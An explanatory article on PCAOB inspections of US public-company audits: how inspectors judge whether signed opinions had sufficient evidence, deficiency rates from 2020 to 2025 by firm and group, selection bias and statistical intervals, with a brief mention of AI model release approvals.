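# PCAOB inspection deficiency rates: how often signed audit opinions lack support, and how approvals of AI models could be inspected

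## What does it mean for a signed audit opinion to be unsupported?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the US regulator of the firms that audit public companies. Every year its inspectors review a selection of finished audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign the opinion that investors read. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits that fail this test. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports a rate of 46% for 2023. The rate had fallen to 23% by 2025.

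The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits in which an accounting firm signed an opinion without doing enough work to support it. The opinion may still have been correct, so the rate is not the share of companies whose accounts were wrong. One can also ask whether enough work supported other signed approvals that rest on a file of evidence, such as a company's decision to release an AI model.

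### Who prepares the accounts and who signs for them

A public company's managers prepare its financial statements, which include the balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and explanatory notes. Managers have a stake in how these look, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires companies to include an independent auditor's opinion in certain filings. A committee of the company's board hires the auditing firm. Under *AS 1000*, the PCAOB's standard on an auditor's general duties, management remains responsible for the statements, and the auditor is responsible for its opinion on them.

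The audit opinion is a single sentence. In the sample report in *AS 3101*, the PCAOB's standard on what an auditor's report must contain, the firm states that the financial statements "present fairly, in all material respects," the company's financial position, results and cash flows under the applicable accounting rules. A misstatement is material if it is big or significant enough to matter to a reasonable investor. A mistake in a large manufacturer's stationery budget, for example, would not be material. An opinion without reservations is called "unqualified", or informally "clean", and companies need one for their SEC filings.

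In the section below the opinion, headed "Basis for Opinion", the firm states that it conducted the audit under PCAOB standards, that those standards require it to seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, and that it believes its work provides a reasonable basis for the opinion. By signing, the firm vouches for the company's accounts and for its own audit work, which is what PCAOB inspectors check.

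Many larger companies also need an audit opinion on their internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the checks a company runs to keep its accounts correct. One example is a rule that the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. Management assesses these controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they are effective. They are ineffective if the company has a "material weakness", a gap serious enough that a material misstatement could go undetected. Whether a company needs this opinion depends on its size and status under SEC rules. "Emerging growth companies", broadly those that listed recently and have revenue below a set ceiling, are exempt. Of the audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2024, 59% included an ICFR opinion.

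### What the auditor needs before signing

An auditor must reach reasonable assurance, which AS 1000 describes as "a high level of assurance" but not absolute assurance. No auditor checks every transaction of a large company, and the model audit report refers to examining evidence "on a test basis". Some risk therefore remains that the auditor will approve accounts containing a material misstatement. The auditor must reduce that risk to an "appropriately low level", but AS 1000 sets no percentage for this and leaves much to professional judgement.

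To support an opinion, the auditor has to gather "sufficient appropriate audit evidence", terms defined in *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on evidence. Sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence. The auditor needs more evidence for riskier items, and less corroboration when the evidence is better. Appropriateness measures quality, which requires that the evidence be relevant to the claim being tested and come from a source the auditor can trust. More of the same evidence cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if nobody has checked the system that produces a company's reports, collecting more reports from it does not help.

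AS 1105 also ranks evidence roughly by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are better than copies. Auditors normally question the company's staff, but the answers alone are not enough to support a conclusion. When auditors use information the company produced, they must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

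When an auditor cannot get the evidence to support a clean opinion, the PCAOB's *AS 3105* allows a qualified opinion, which states a reservation, or a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give any opinion. If the auditor has no reasonable basis for an opinion, PCAOB standards require the auditor to issue a disclaimer or withdraw from the engagement. These outcomes are unwelcome to a client that needs a clean opinion for its filings.

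### Why Congress created an inspector

Before 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself. Its own body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the audit standards, and firms reviewed one another's work. Two failures discredited that arrangement. The energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, and in June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had misreported billions of dollars of costs. Arthur Andersen had given both companies clean opinions. That July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. The U.S. Code requires the Board to register the firms that audit public companies, set the standards they follow, and inspect them, subject to SEC oversight.

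The new regulator adopted the Institute's standards on an interim basis in 2003. Those covering the auditor's general responsibilities stayed in force until AS 1000 replaced them more than twenty years later (Federal Register, 2024). But someone outside the profession could now inspect the audit files right away. The PCAOB (2025) counts over 1,600 registered firms worldwide. In 2024 its staff inspected 171 firms for their public-company work and reviewed portions of more than 800 audits.

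### One inspection from start to finish

An invented case illustrates the procedure. Harrow Pumps, a listed manufacturer, reports sales of $400 million for 2025. Its auditor is a firm with 150 public-company clients. The audit team's only check on the sales figure is to ask Harrow's finance department for a report listing the year's sales and confirm that the total matches the accounts. The team doesn't trace any of the listed sales to a contract, delivery note or customer payment, or test the controls over the system that generated the list. In late February 2026, the firm signs a clean opinion.

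With 150 such clients, the firm can expect an inspection every year. The U.S. Code requires annual inspections for firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies, and inspections at least every three years for firms that audit 100 or fewer. Only 14 firms were in the annual group in 2024: the six largest US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Grant Thornton) and eight others.

The inspectors choose which audits to inspect, and the firm has no influence on the choice. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that staff pick most audits because they see a heightened risk of material misstatement, taking into account the industry, changes in the company's market value, the partner in charge and earlier findings. They select the rest at random, which keeps firms from predicting which audits will be inspected. Most of the audits are recent, and inspectors usually begin within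 seven months of the auditor's report. For Harrow, that would mean before the end of September 2026.

Inspectors review selected parts of an audit, called focus areas, rather than redoing the whole audit. They tend to choose areas where the accounting is complex, the risk of a material misstatement is high, or firms have repeatedly fallen short. They often choose revenue. They also add some plainer areas, such as accruals or expenses, to see how auditors handle routine work. If an inspection produces no findings, that result applies only to the areas examined.

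For each focus area, the inspectors read the workpapers, which record what the firm did and concluded, and interview the people who did the work. The PCAOB's inspection rules, *Section 4. Inspections*, require the firm to cooperate, which includes giving access to any record in its possession and answering questions. The workpapers should be final by the time the inspectors read them. Firms used to have 45 days after releasing an audit report to assemble the final set of documents. The PCAOB has cut this to 14 days, starting with the larger firms, partly to leave less time for improper changes.

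However, inspectors have only the information the auditor retained and the company's public disclosures, according to the PCAOB's 2026 inspection procedures. They cannot question Harrow's managers or go through its books.

The inspectors find the sales report in the Harrow file but no sign of a test. They first discuss this with the firm, which may produce more documents. If they still see a problem, they issue a written notice of the possible deficiency, called a comment form, and the firm may answer in writing. The PCAOB considers any answer before deciding whether to include the matter in the inspection report. Some findings depend on judgement, and firms do not always accept them, but this one would be hard to contest.

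The firm next receives a draft of the report and has 30 days to respond, or longer if the Board allows it. The Board can adopt the draft, revise it, or send its staff back for more work. It must attach the firm's response, with confidential material removed, to the final report. A firm that responded to the draft and still disagrees with the final assessment can ask the SEC for a review within another 30 days. Under the statute, the firm can't use the usual routes to appeal the SEC's decision to the courts.

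Finally, the Board sends the report to the SEC and to state regulators, and publishes most of it after a delay that varies. The PCAOB released the 2024 reports on the six largest firms in March 2025, but the next set did not come out until 13 August 2026, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). An investor in Harrow would learn little from the report in any case, because the PCAOB does not name the audited companies. Harrow would appear as something like "Issuer A", usually with its industry.

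### The parts of an inspection report

| Part | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm, when it signed, lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion on the accounts, on ICFR, or on both | The public |
| I.B | Certain other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | The public |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of SEC or PCAOB rules on the auditor's independence from the client | The public |
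| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system | The firm and regulators; the public only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months |

The deficiency rate counts only Part I.A findings, so it leaves out many audits in which inspectors found something wrong. For example, if a firm has solid evidence for its opinion but omits a required notice to the client's audit committee, the omission would appear in Part I.B and not affect the rate. In 2024, about three quarters of the audits that the PCAOB reviewed had at least one deficiency of some kind, while its estimate for Part I.A was 39%.

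The deficiency rate in the PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* counts every audit with at least one Part I.A deficiency, including audits whose only deficiencies concern the ICFR opinion. An audit can therefore count as deficient even though inspectors found no fault with the evidence for the financial statements.

Part II covers the firm's quality control system, which is the rules, reviews and monitoring meant to keep audits across the firm up to standard. Inspectors look at how the firm's leaders talk about quality, how it pays and promotes partners, how it chooses clients, and what its own inspections find. They also look for patterns across audits. If several teams at Harrow's auditor had relied on untested company reports, the inspectors might conclude that the firm's training or supervision was at fault, and that criticism would go into Part II.

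Congress barred the PCAOB from publishing these criticisms if the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. This gives the firm a reason to fix the problems, but it also means that investors and audit committees cannot tell from the public report whether a firm is fixing a serious weakness or has none. The PCAOB warns readers not to infer a Part II criticism from the number of findings in Part I.

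In 2024 the Board ruled on firms' efforts to fix the problems criticized in 101 inspection reports, and in about 34% of cases it found that the firm had left at least one unfixed. In March 2026 the Board published more of an earlier report because the firm had not satisfied it in time (PCAOB, 2026).

Parts of this system are about to change. A new quality control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*, 2026). The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, April 2026). A council of outside advisers that the PCAOB set up in May has also been discussing inspection reports and remediation (PCAOB, 2026).

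### An unsupported opinion and a false one

Harrow's audit belongs in Part I.A, but we don't yet know whether Harrow really sold $400 million of pumps. If it did, the opinion was true, even though the audit firm lacked adequate grounds for giving it. Suppose instead that Harrow's staff had booked $40 million of January deliveries in December, enough to make the accounts materially wrong. The opinion was then false. The auditor's file and the inspectors' finding are the same in both cases.

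PCAOB staff write in the appendix of their 2024 update that a Part I.A finding "does not necessarily mean that the financial statements are materially misstated". It does mean that when the firm issued its opinion, nobody could rely on it for reasonable assurance. Similarly, a surveyor who certifies a roof without going up to look gives the buyer no assurance, even if the roof is sound. The auditor's case is arguably worse, because the firm has also declared in writing that its work provides a reasonable basis for its opinion.

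Firms often respond to a finding by doing more audit work. Harrow's auditor might now trace a sample of sales from the list to contracts and delivery notes, then look for a sample of delivery notes in the list. If everything agrees, the original opinion stands and now has evidence to support it. If the auditor finds the January deliveries, Harrow may have to issue a restatement, a correction of accounts it has already published, and the auditor may have to reissue its opinion. Inspectors can seldom determine for themselves whether the accounts are right, because they see so little of the company. Occasionally they have enough information to show that the accounts appear to be wrong, and the PCAOB puts audits with an incorrect opinion in a separate category within Part I.A.

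An opinion can also be supported but false. Suppose the team had tested Harrow's sales thoroughly, but Harrow's managers had deceived it with expertly forged contracts and the help of a dishonest customer. Under AS 1105, auditors need not be experts in authenticating documents, but they must follow up any sign that a document is not genuine. If there was no such sign, the firm could have fully met the evidence standard and still signed a false opinion, because an audit provides reasonable rather than absolute assurance. If the fraud were discovered later, that would not by itself give inspectors grounds for a Part I.A finding, because they judge what the firm had done by the time it signed.

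The PCAOB also does not treat a finding as a ruling that the firm has committed an offence or owes damages, and it reaches findings without the hearing that such a ruling would need. Inspectors who suspect misconduct can refer the case to the Board's enforcement division or to the SEC, either of which would have to investigate it separately.

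## How often have inspectors found opinions unsupported?

In 2025 the PCAOB's inspectors reviewed parts of 780 public-company audits and found that in 23% of them, or roughly 180, the auditor had signed the opinion without enough evidence. In 2023 they found the same in 46% of 791 audits, or about 360. The 2025 rate is the lowest since at least 2020.

PCAOB staff released the latest figures on 22 October 2026 in a report that PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates* lists as "Staff Update on 2025 Inspections of Public Company Audits". Jha (2026) gives the report's main numbers in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The rates for 2020 to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*.

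### All firms and the Big Four

| Inspection year | Rate, all firms | Audits inspected, all firms | Rate, Big Four | Big Four audits with unsupported opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | – | 12% | – |
| 2021 | 34% | – | 16% | – |
| 2022 | 40% | 708 | 26% | – |
| 2023 | 46% | 791 | 26% | 59 of 230 |
| 2024 | 39%, later revised to 38% | 803 | 20% | 50 of 255 |
| 2025 | 23% | 780 | 8% | 20 of 256 |

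The totals for 2022 to 2024 are sums of the counts PCAOB staff give for each group of firms. CFO Brew's *Big Four audit deficiencies are 'leveling off,' PCAOB says* (2024) also reports 230 Big Four audits for 2023.

Inspectors mostly look at audits of the previous year's accounts, so the 2020 row largely covers audits of 2019 accounts. Auditors finished much of that work before the pandemic forced them to work from home. The rate then rose for three years in a row, and PCAOB staff describe a trend of "rising deficiency rates coming out of the pandemic".

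The Big Four's rate was 14 to 20 percentage points below the all-firm rate in every year of the table. The real gap may be wider. The PCAOB notes that the audits with an ICFR opinion are mainly those of firms in the big global networks, so a Big Four audit often has two opinions that can fail, while a small firm's audit usually has one.

The all-firm rate gives every inspected audit the same weight, whether the client is a large bank or a small biotech company. The Big Four audit about 80% of the US stock market by value, but they performed only a third of the audits inspected in 2025. The Big Four column is therefore more relevant than the all-firm column to someone who owns a broad index fund.

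Between 2024 and 2025, the number of inspected audits with an unsupported opinion fell by about 125. The Big Four accounted for 30 of that drop, and BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms, for another 12. The remaining two thirds came from smaller US firms and foreign firms, whose combined rate of unsupported opinions fell from about 46% to about 30%.

The PCAOB also inspected fewer firms in 2025, 143 compared with 171 the year before, but the shift in the mix of firm groups explains almost none of the drop in the overall rate. Applying each group's 2025 rate to the number of audits inspected in that group in 2024 still gives an overall rate of about 23%. If the PCAOB skipped some of the weaker firms within a group, that group's rate could have fallen without any firm improving, and this check wouldn't detect it.

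### The six largest firms

Each of the six largest US firms has its own inspection report, so their audits can be counted one by one. The table draws on Ho and Flook and on Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The counts of deficient audits for EY in 2023 and for Deloitte and KPMG in 2025 are calculated from the published percentages.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Three years together |
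|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% (12 of 56) | 14% (9 of 63) | 5% (3 of 64) | 13% (24 of 183) |
| EY | 37% (22 of 59) | 28% (18 of 64) | 5% (3 of 64) | 23% (43 of 187) |
| KPMG | 26% (15 of 58) | 20% (13 of 64) | 13% (8 of 64) | 19% (36 of 186) |
| PwC | 18% (10 of 57) | 16% (10 of 64) | 9% (6 of 64) | 14% (26 of 185) |
| BDO | 86% (25 of 29) | 60% (18 of 30) | 34% (10 of 29) | 60% (53 of 88) |
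| Grant Thornton | 54% (15 of 28) | 48% (13 of 27) | 33% (9 of 27) | 45% (37 of 82) |

These percentages are based on small numbers of audits, so a single audit moves a Big Four firm's rate by about 1.6 points and BDO's or Grant Thornton's by more than three. In 2025, Deloitte and PwC were three audits apart. Single-year rankings are therefore unreliable, and the three-year rates in the last column are a better guide. EY, for example, tied for the best result in 2025 but has the highest three-year rate of the Big Four.

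EY also accounts for half of the Big Four's improvement in 2025, with 15 of the 30 fewer deficient audits. Deloitte, KPMG and PwC each had four to six fewer than the year before, and any one of those declines could be luck. The combined fall, from 50 deficient audits in 255 to 20 in 256, is harder to attribute to luck. If the PCAOB had drawn the audits at random in both years, chance would produce a drop that large less than once in a thousand times. It does not draw most of them at random, so the calculation rules out only chance variation in small samples. The cause could still be better audits, a different choice of audits or more lenient inspectors. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) raises the suspicion that inspectors were under pressure to go easy on the largest firms.

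Low rates at the biggest firms have some precedent. Deloitte had two deficient audits out of 53 in 2020, or 4%, slightly better than its 2025 result. EY, however, told Ho and Flook that its 5% was the best result in the firm's history.

BDO's record stands out as poor, even after a steep improvement. In 2023, inspectors found adequate support for the opinions in only four of the 29 BDO audits they reviewed. In 2025, they found it in 19 of 29, so about a third of the opinions still lacked support.

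The gap between the Big Four and the other two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also appears in the results for revenue, the area that inspectors reviewed most often at all six firms. In 2025 they found deficiencies in eight of the 185 Big Four audits where they examined revenue (4%), and in eight of 42 at BDO and Grant Thornton together (19%). This is evidence against the explanation that inspectors looked at harder parts of BDO's and Grant Thornton's audits. However, the firms' clients differ, and one company's revenue can be much harder to audit than another's.

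### Smaller firms and foreign firms

The PCAOB sorts the remaining firms by size, location and membership of a global network. A network is a group of legally separate firms, usually sharing a brand, that serve clients across borders. The 2024 column shows the revised rates that Jha reports, with the PCAOB's first estimate in brackets where it differed.

| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
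| Six largest US firms | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public-company clients, inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer such clients, inspected at least every three years | 65% | 53% (56%) | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 35% | 24% (26%) | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

The sharpest change is in the second row, which covers mid-sized firms such as RSM, Crowe and Baker Tilly (eight firms in 2024). Their combined rate was 51% in 2022, 53% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. As late as July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reported that they still had trouble checking clients' revenues and cash flows. The rate fell to 18% in the 2025 inspections.

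A fall of 34 points in one year, after three years of no movement, needs explaining at least as much as the Big Four's fall, although it has attracted less attention. Changes in membership may have contributed, because the group has so few firms that a single arrival or departure can matter. But when the PCAOB replaced B F Borgers with another firm in 2024, the rate changed by only one point. Logothetis, the PCAOB's chair, said in October 2026 that the staff were still working to identify what produced the 2025 results.

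Comparisons between years are weaker for the small US firms in the third row, because the firms behind the 32% in 2025 are largely different from those behind the 53% in 2024. Some years also include more first-time inspections than others, and firms do badly in those. In 2023 inspectors found unsupported opinions at 96% of the unaffiliated firms on the three-year cycle that they were inspecting for the first time, according to CFO Dive. That figure counts firms with at least one such audit, so it is higher than a share of audits would be, but it suggests that many small firms had been signing opinions for public companies without meeting the evidence standard before their first inspection.

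Foreign members of the global networks were the only group whose rate rose in 2025. In 2024 their rate was 24%, close to the 26% at the six largest US firms. In 2025 it was twice the rate at those US firms. Whatever lowered the rate in the United States did not have the same effect abroad, even at firms in the same networks. The set of foreign members inspected also changes, however, and that alone may explain their two-point rise.

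Other foreign firms have the worst record. In each of the last three years, inspectors found more than half of the audits they reviewed in this group deficient, meaning the opinions lacked adequate support. They inspected only 51 of the group's audits in 2024, so each audit moved that year's rate by about two points. The rate fell to 58% in 2025, a drop too large to be explained by one or two audits.

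### Before 2020, and breaks in the series

The table of yearly rates starts in 2020, which seems to have been a low point. Richard Palmer, an accounting scholar, charted the results in "Insights from Fifteen Years of PCAOB Inspections" in the *CPA Journal*. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* reproduces the chart and describes a slow decline in the Big Four's rate through the 2010s, followed by a steep climb in the 2020s. The 12% rate in 2020 was the end of a decade of improvement rather than the normal level, and the rise to 26% in 2022 and 2023 undid part of that improvement.

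Comparisons over such a long period require care because the inspection reports have changed. In the PCAOB speech *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a Board member explains that the first Board chose to publish some inspection findings and leave others out, and that its successors revisited that choice after 15 years. A count of every published finding, including those now in Part I.B, would jump when the format changed, even if auditors' work stayed the same. A long series therefore has to count only unsupported opinions.

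The inspectors' work also changes from year to year. In 2024 the PCAOB reviewed more audits at the firms it inspects annually, in response to higher risks in certain industries. It also began performing certain procedures on every audit it inspected, to make the results more consistent. The second change should make later years easier to compare with one another, but it makes them harder to compare with earlier years.

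The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* goes further and warns that results may not be comparable between firms or years. The Center represents the audit profession, which has an interest in playing down bad results, but the warning applies equally to good ones. How inspectors worked could partly explain the fall to 23% as well as the rise to 46%.

The PCAOB publishes its yearly summary before all the inspections are final, so some rates are later revised. Its first figure for 2024, released in March 2025, included audits for which inspectors had issued, or expected to issue, a comment form that might lead to a Part I.A finding. Some of those audits evidently did not lead to findings, since the overall rate later fell from 39% to 38% and the rate for small US firms from 56% to 53%. The staff also mistakenly gave the 2023 rate for mid-sized US firms as 51%, which was the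 2022 figure, and later corrected it to 53%. These revisions are too small to change the overall pattern.

### Brokerage audits

The PCAOB also inspects the audits of brokers and dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account, and the results there are worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) reports that the sample was 103 audits by 61 firms, so about 68 had faults. The most common problems were in auditing revenue, evaluating audit results, and testing journal entries, the individual postings to a company's books.

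Bloomberg Tax's 66% is for brokerage audits that failed to meet US standards, a broader category than the 23% of public-company audits whose opinions lacked enough evidence. The two figures therefore don't show that brokerage audits are three times as bad. If the 66% includes lesser breaches, it is better compared with the share of public-company audits that had any deficiency, which was about three quarters in 2024, and the two kinds of audit then look similar.

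The PCAOB also inspects other work by brokerages' auditors and reports those results separately. A broker that holds customers' money or securities generally must report on its compliance with the rules that protect them, and the auditor examines that report. A broker that claims an exemption from those rules needs only a review, a lighter check. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Annual Report on Interim Inspections of Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) notes that in 2025 the deficiency rate fell for examinations at the largest audit firms and stayed about the same for reviews.

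These inspections have run for years under an interim programme. On 19 November 2026 the PCAOB proposed a rule to make the programme permanent, and Logothetis wants the rule in place by early 2027.

### Other countries

The broadest international figure comes from the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, which includes the PCAOB. Each year it surveys its members on their inspection findings at firms affiliated with the six largest global networks. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that 47% of inspected audits had at least one finding in 2014, 26% in 2022, 34% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

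The global and US rates have moved in opposite directions for much of the past six years. The global rate reached its low in 2022, when the US rates had been climbing for two years. It has risen every year since, while the US rates have dropped by half or more from their peaks. A worldwide change in how the big networks audit should push both in the same direction, so the recent US fall probably has mostly domestic causes. The deficiency rate in the PCAOB's own inspections of foreign network members rose slightly in 2025, which fits that explanation.

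The levels are harder to compare than the trends. The Forum's survey leaves out small firms with no link to a big network, which have the highest rates in the PCAOB's results. The US rate to compare with 35% is therefore the 13% for the six largest firms, not the 23% for all firms. Even that comparison is inexact, because the survey combines results from many regulators that select audits and record findings under their own procedures. A stricter regulator will report more findings for audits of the same quality, and the global average also depends on how many audits each country contributes.

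Britain's Financial Reporting Council has long graded audits on a scale from good, through limited improvements required, to significant improvements required. Its headline figure is the share of audits in the top two grades, so an audit that needs limited improvements counts as a success even though inspectors found something wrong with it. Subtracting that figure from 100 gives the share of audits that needed more than limited improvements, which is a judgement about the overall quality of the work. The PCAOB applies a narrower test, under which a single serious gap in the evidence puts an audit in Part I.A, however good the rest of the file may be.

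## Does the rate among inspected audits hold for all audits?

The headline rate covers only the audits that inspectors chose and the parts of them that they read, so the rate for all public-company audits could be higher or lower. The best available check is the minority of audits that the PCAOB picks at random. In 2024, about 19% of those had a Part I.A deficiency, compared with about 37% of the audits that staff picked for risk.

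The PCAOB does not claim that the deficiency rate among inspected audits holds for all audits. It warns on its inspection data page that the inspected audits are not "a representative sample" of a firm's work, and it states in its procedures for 2025 that an inspection report is neither a balanced report card nor an overall rating tool.

### How the choice of audits raises the rate

Of the audits that PCAOB staff inspected in 2024 at firms inspected every year, they chose about 77% based on risk and about 18% at random. The other 5% went to a "target team", a group of inspectors who study a few topics each year, such as biotech startups or an auditor's first audit of a company.

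According to the PCAOB, the 2024 selections favoured regional banks, mutual funds holding assets with no readily available market price, companies involved in mergers, and technology companies with complex revenue. An auditor has more ways to fall short on a bank with many hard-to-value loans than on a company with one product and a few customers. A sample weighted towards difficult audits should therefore have a higher deficiency rate than audits in general.

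The criteria also change from year to year. For 2025, the PCAOB prioritized the financial, real estate and information technology sectors, along with sectors where inspectors had previously found more deficiencies (Ohio Society of CPAs, 2024). In its inspection report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) confirms that it still made most of the 2025 selections because of heightened risk.

If staff became better at picking weak audits to inspect, the deficiency rate would rise even if the auditors' work had not changed. Logothetis's plan to draw on firms' assessments of risky clients could have that effect. According to Bloomberg Law, he also told an advisory group that the new approach might mean inspecting more audits. A bigger sample would not be more representative if staff also chose the extra audits for risk.

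Inspectors have fewer audits to choose from at smaller firms. In 2024 the PCAOB reviewed about 31 audits at each of the 14 firms it inspects every year, but only two or three at each of the other 157. Some foreign firms audit a single US-listed company, so inspectors can only review that company's current audit or an earlier one. Risk-based selection of audits probably distorts the results less at smaller firms, although the PCAOB still decides which of them to inspect in a given year.

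### How partial reading lowers the rate

Inspectors read only selected areas of each audit, so they miss any deficiencies in the other areas, which makes the rate too low. According to the PCAOB's procedures, an inspection is not designed to find every deficiency.

Inspectors concentrate on the areas where they expect trouble, so they probably catch a good share of the serious gaps. But they also sample simpler areas that are rarely reviewed. According to the PCAOB, they found a deficiency in 14% of these areas in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, mostly in accruals, debt, equity and expenses. Staff expected all of these deficiencies to go into Part I.A.

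As a rough calculation, suppose an audit passes inspection but has five other areas that inspectors didn't read, each with a 10% chance of containing a deficiency. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one deficiency would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The real probability is lower, because weak work tends to cluster in the same audits and an audit that has passed so far is likely to be one of the better ones. Inspectors also choose some of the areas they read because those areas carry a risk of misstatement, so the unread areas may have fewer deficiencies. Still, clustering would have to be implausibly strong to reduce the probability to zero.

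Random selection corrects for bias in which audits are inspected, but not for partial reading, because inspectors still read only parts of a randomly chosen audit.

### Random and risk-based selections compared

The percentages in this table come from the PCAOB staff update of March 2025. The numbers of audits are estimates from its charts.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selections, approximate number | 65 | 78 |
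| Random selections with any deficiency | 67% | 76% |
| Random selections with a Part I.A deficiency | 39% | 19% |
| Risk-based selections, approximate number | 316 | 334 |
| Risk-based selections with any deficiency | 67% | 74% |
| Risk-based selections with a Part I.A deficiency | 40% | 37% |

Jha's account of the 2025 results gives rates by type of firm but not by selection method, so the comparison stops at 2024.

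Inspectors reviewed 312 audits at the six largest US firms and 122 at the eight other firms inspected every year. The 2024 estimate of 78 random selections is 18% of these 434 audits.

The comparison between random selections (19% deficient) and risk-based ones (37%) appears to cover only the yearly inspected firms. Both rates are below the staff's first estimate of 39% for all firms in 2024, and the target team inspected too few audits to make up the difference. The rates do fit the yearly inspected firms alone, where about 33% of audits (144 of 434) were deficient. Applying the two rates to the random and risk-based selections gives about 139 deficient audits, which leaves a plausible five or so for the target team.

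The 19% rate for randomly chosen audits should therefore be compared with the 33% rate for all inspected audits at the same firms, not with the headline rate. At these firms, which are inspected yearly, the difference in 2024 was about 14 percentage points.

The 19% is imprecise because it comes from only 78 audits, 15 of them deficient. Its 95% interval runs from about 12% to 29%. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The count of 78 is approximate. The random share was between 16% and 21% in each year from 2022 to 2024, which would mean 69 to 91 audits, but a count anywhere in that range would move the ends of the interval by less than two percentage points.

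Even the top of that range is below the 33% rate for all inspected audits at these firms, so selecting audits for risk probably raised the rate, at least in 2024.

### Why the gap was missing in 2023

In 2023, randomly chosen audits had deficiencies almost as often as audits chosen for risk, but in 2024 they had them only about half as often. If risk-based selection works, randomly chosen audits should have a lower deficiency rate every year.

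Small samples could explain much of the difference between the two years. In 2023 the gap was one point, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true gap could have been as wide as 14 points. In 2024 it was 18 points, with a margin of about 10, so the true gap could have been as narrow as eight. A steady gap of around 12 points would fit both years.

Luck is a weaker explanation for the fall in the deficiency rate among randomly selected audits, from 39% to 19%. If the underlying rate had not changed, samples of this size would differ by that much only once or twice in a hundred tries. Ordinary audits at these firms probably improved, or at least did better under inspection. It is less clear that they improved more than the risky ones, whose rate fell by only three points.

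The mix of firms may also have differed between the random selections and the inspected audits as a whole. The 2024 rate was 20% at the Big Four and about 53% across the other ten firms inspected every year. Big Four audits made up 59% of all inspected audits at these 14 firms. If they had made up 85% of the random selections, the expected rate among those selections would have been about 25%, even if risk had no effect. The staff's figures combine all 14 firms, so they don't show whether the mix differed.

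The two kinds of audit may really have improved at different speeds. PCAOB staff reported that the larger firms had trained their junior staff more, brought teams back on site and tightened supervision, and that many of these changes dated from 2023. Such measures might improve routine audits sooner than audits that depend on a difficult valuation.

The figures for lesser breaches complicate that account. Among random selections, the share with only lesser breaches, such as a missing notice to the audit committee, doubled from 28% to 57%, because the share with a Part I.A deficiency halved while the share with any deficiency rose from 67% to 76%. Among risk-based selections, the share with only lesser breaches rose from 27% to 37%. Inspectors may have found more of these breaches in both groups because of the procedures they began applying to every audit in 2024, but that does not explain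 why the share rose so much more among random selections.

The 2023 result also raises the possibility that the staff's selection method didn't favor weak audits. Staff look mainly for a high risk that the company's accounts are wrong. Audit firms can see the same risk and may put their best people on those clients. A low-risk company with a complacent audit team could then be as likely to have an unsupported opinion as a troubled bank.

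### What 64 audits show about one firm

EY and Deloitte each had three deficient audits out of 64 in 2025, a rate of 4.7%. If the PCAOB had drawn the 64 audits at random from all of a firm's audits, the 95% interval for the firm's true rate would run from about 1.6% to 12.9%.

These limits come from the Wilson method. The textbook shortcut is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much a sample's rate typically differs from the true one. For three in 64, this gives a range of −0.5% to 9.9%, which includes impossible negative rates. The shortcut fails here because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which is unreliable when so few audits are deficient.

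The Wilson method instead calculates a standard error for each possible true rate. For a true rate *p* and a sample of *n* audits, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The interval contains every *p* that is within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed rate, which here is 4.7% (three deficient audits in 64). If the true rate were 12.9%, the standard error would be 4.2 points, and the observed rate would be about 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. If the true rate were 1.6%, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and the observed rate would be about 1.96 standard errors above it. True rates between 1.6% and 12.9% are therefore compatible with the sample.

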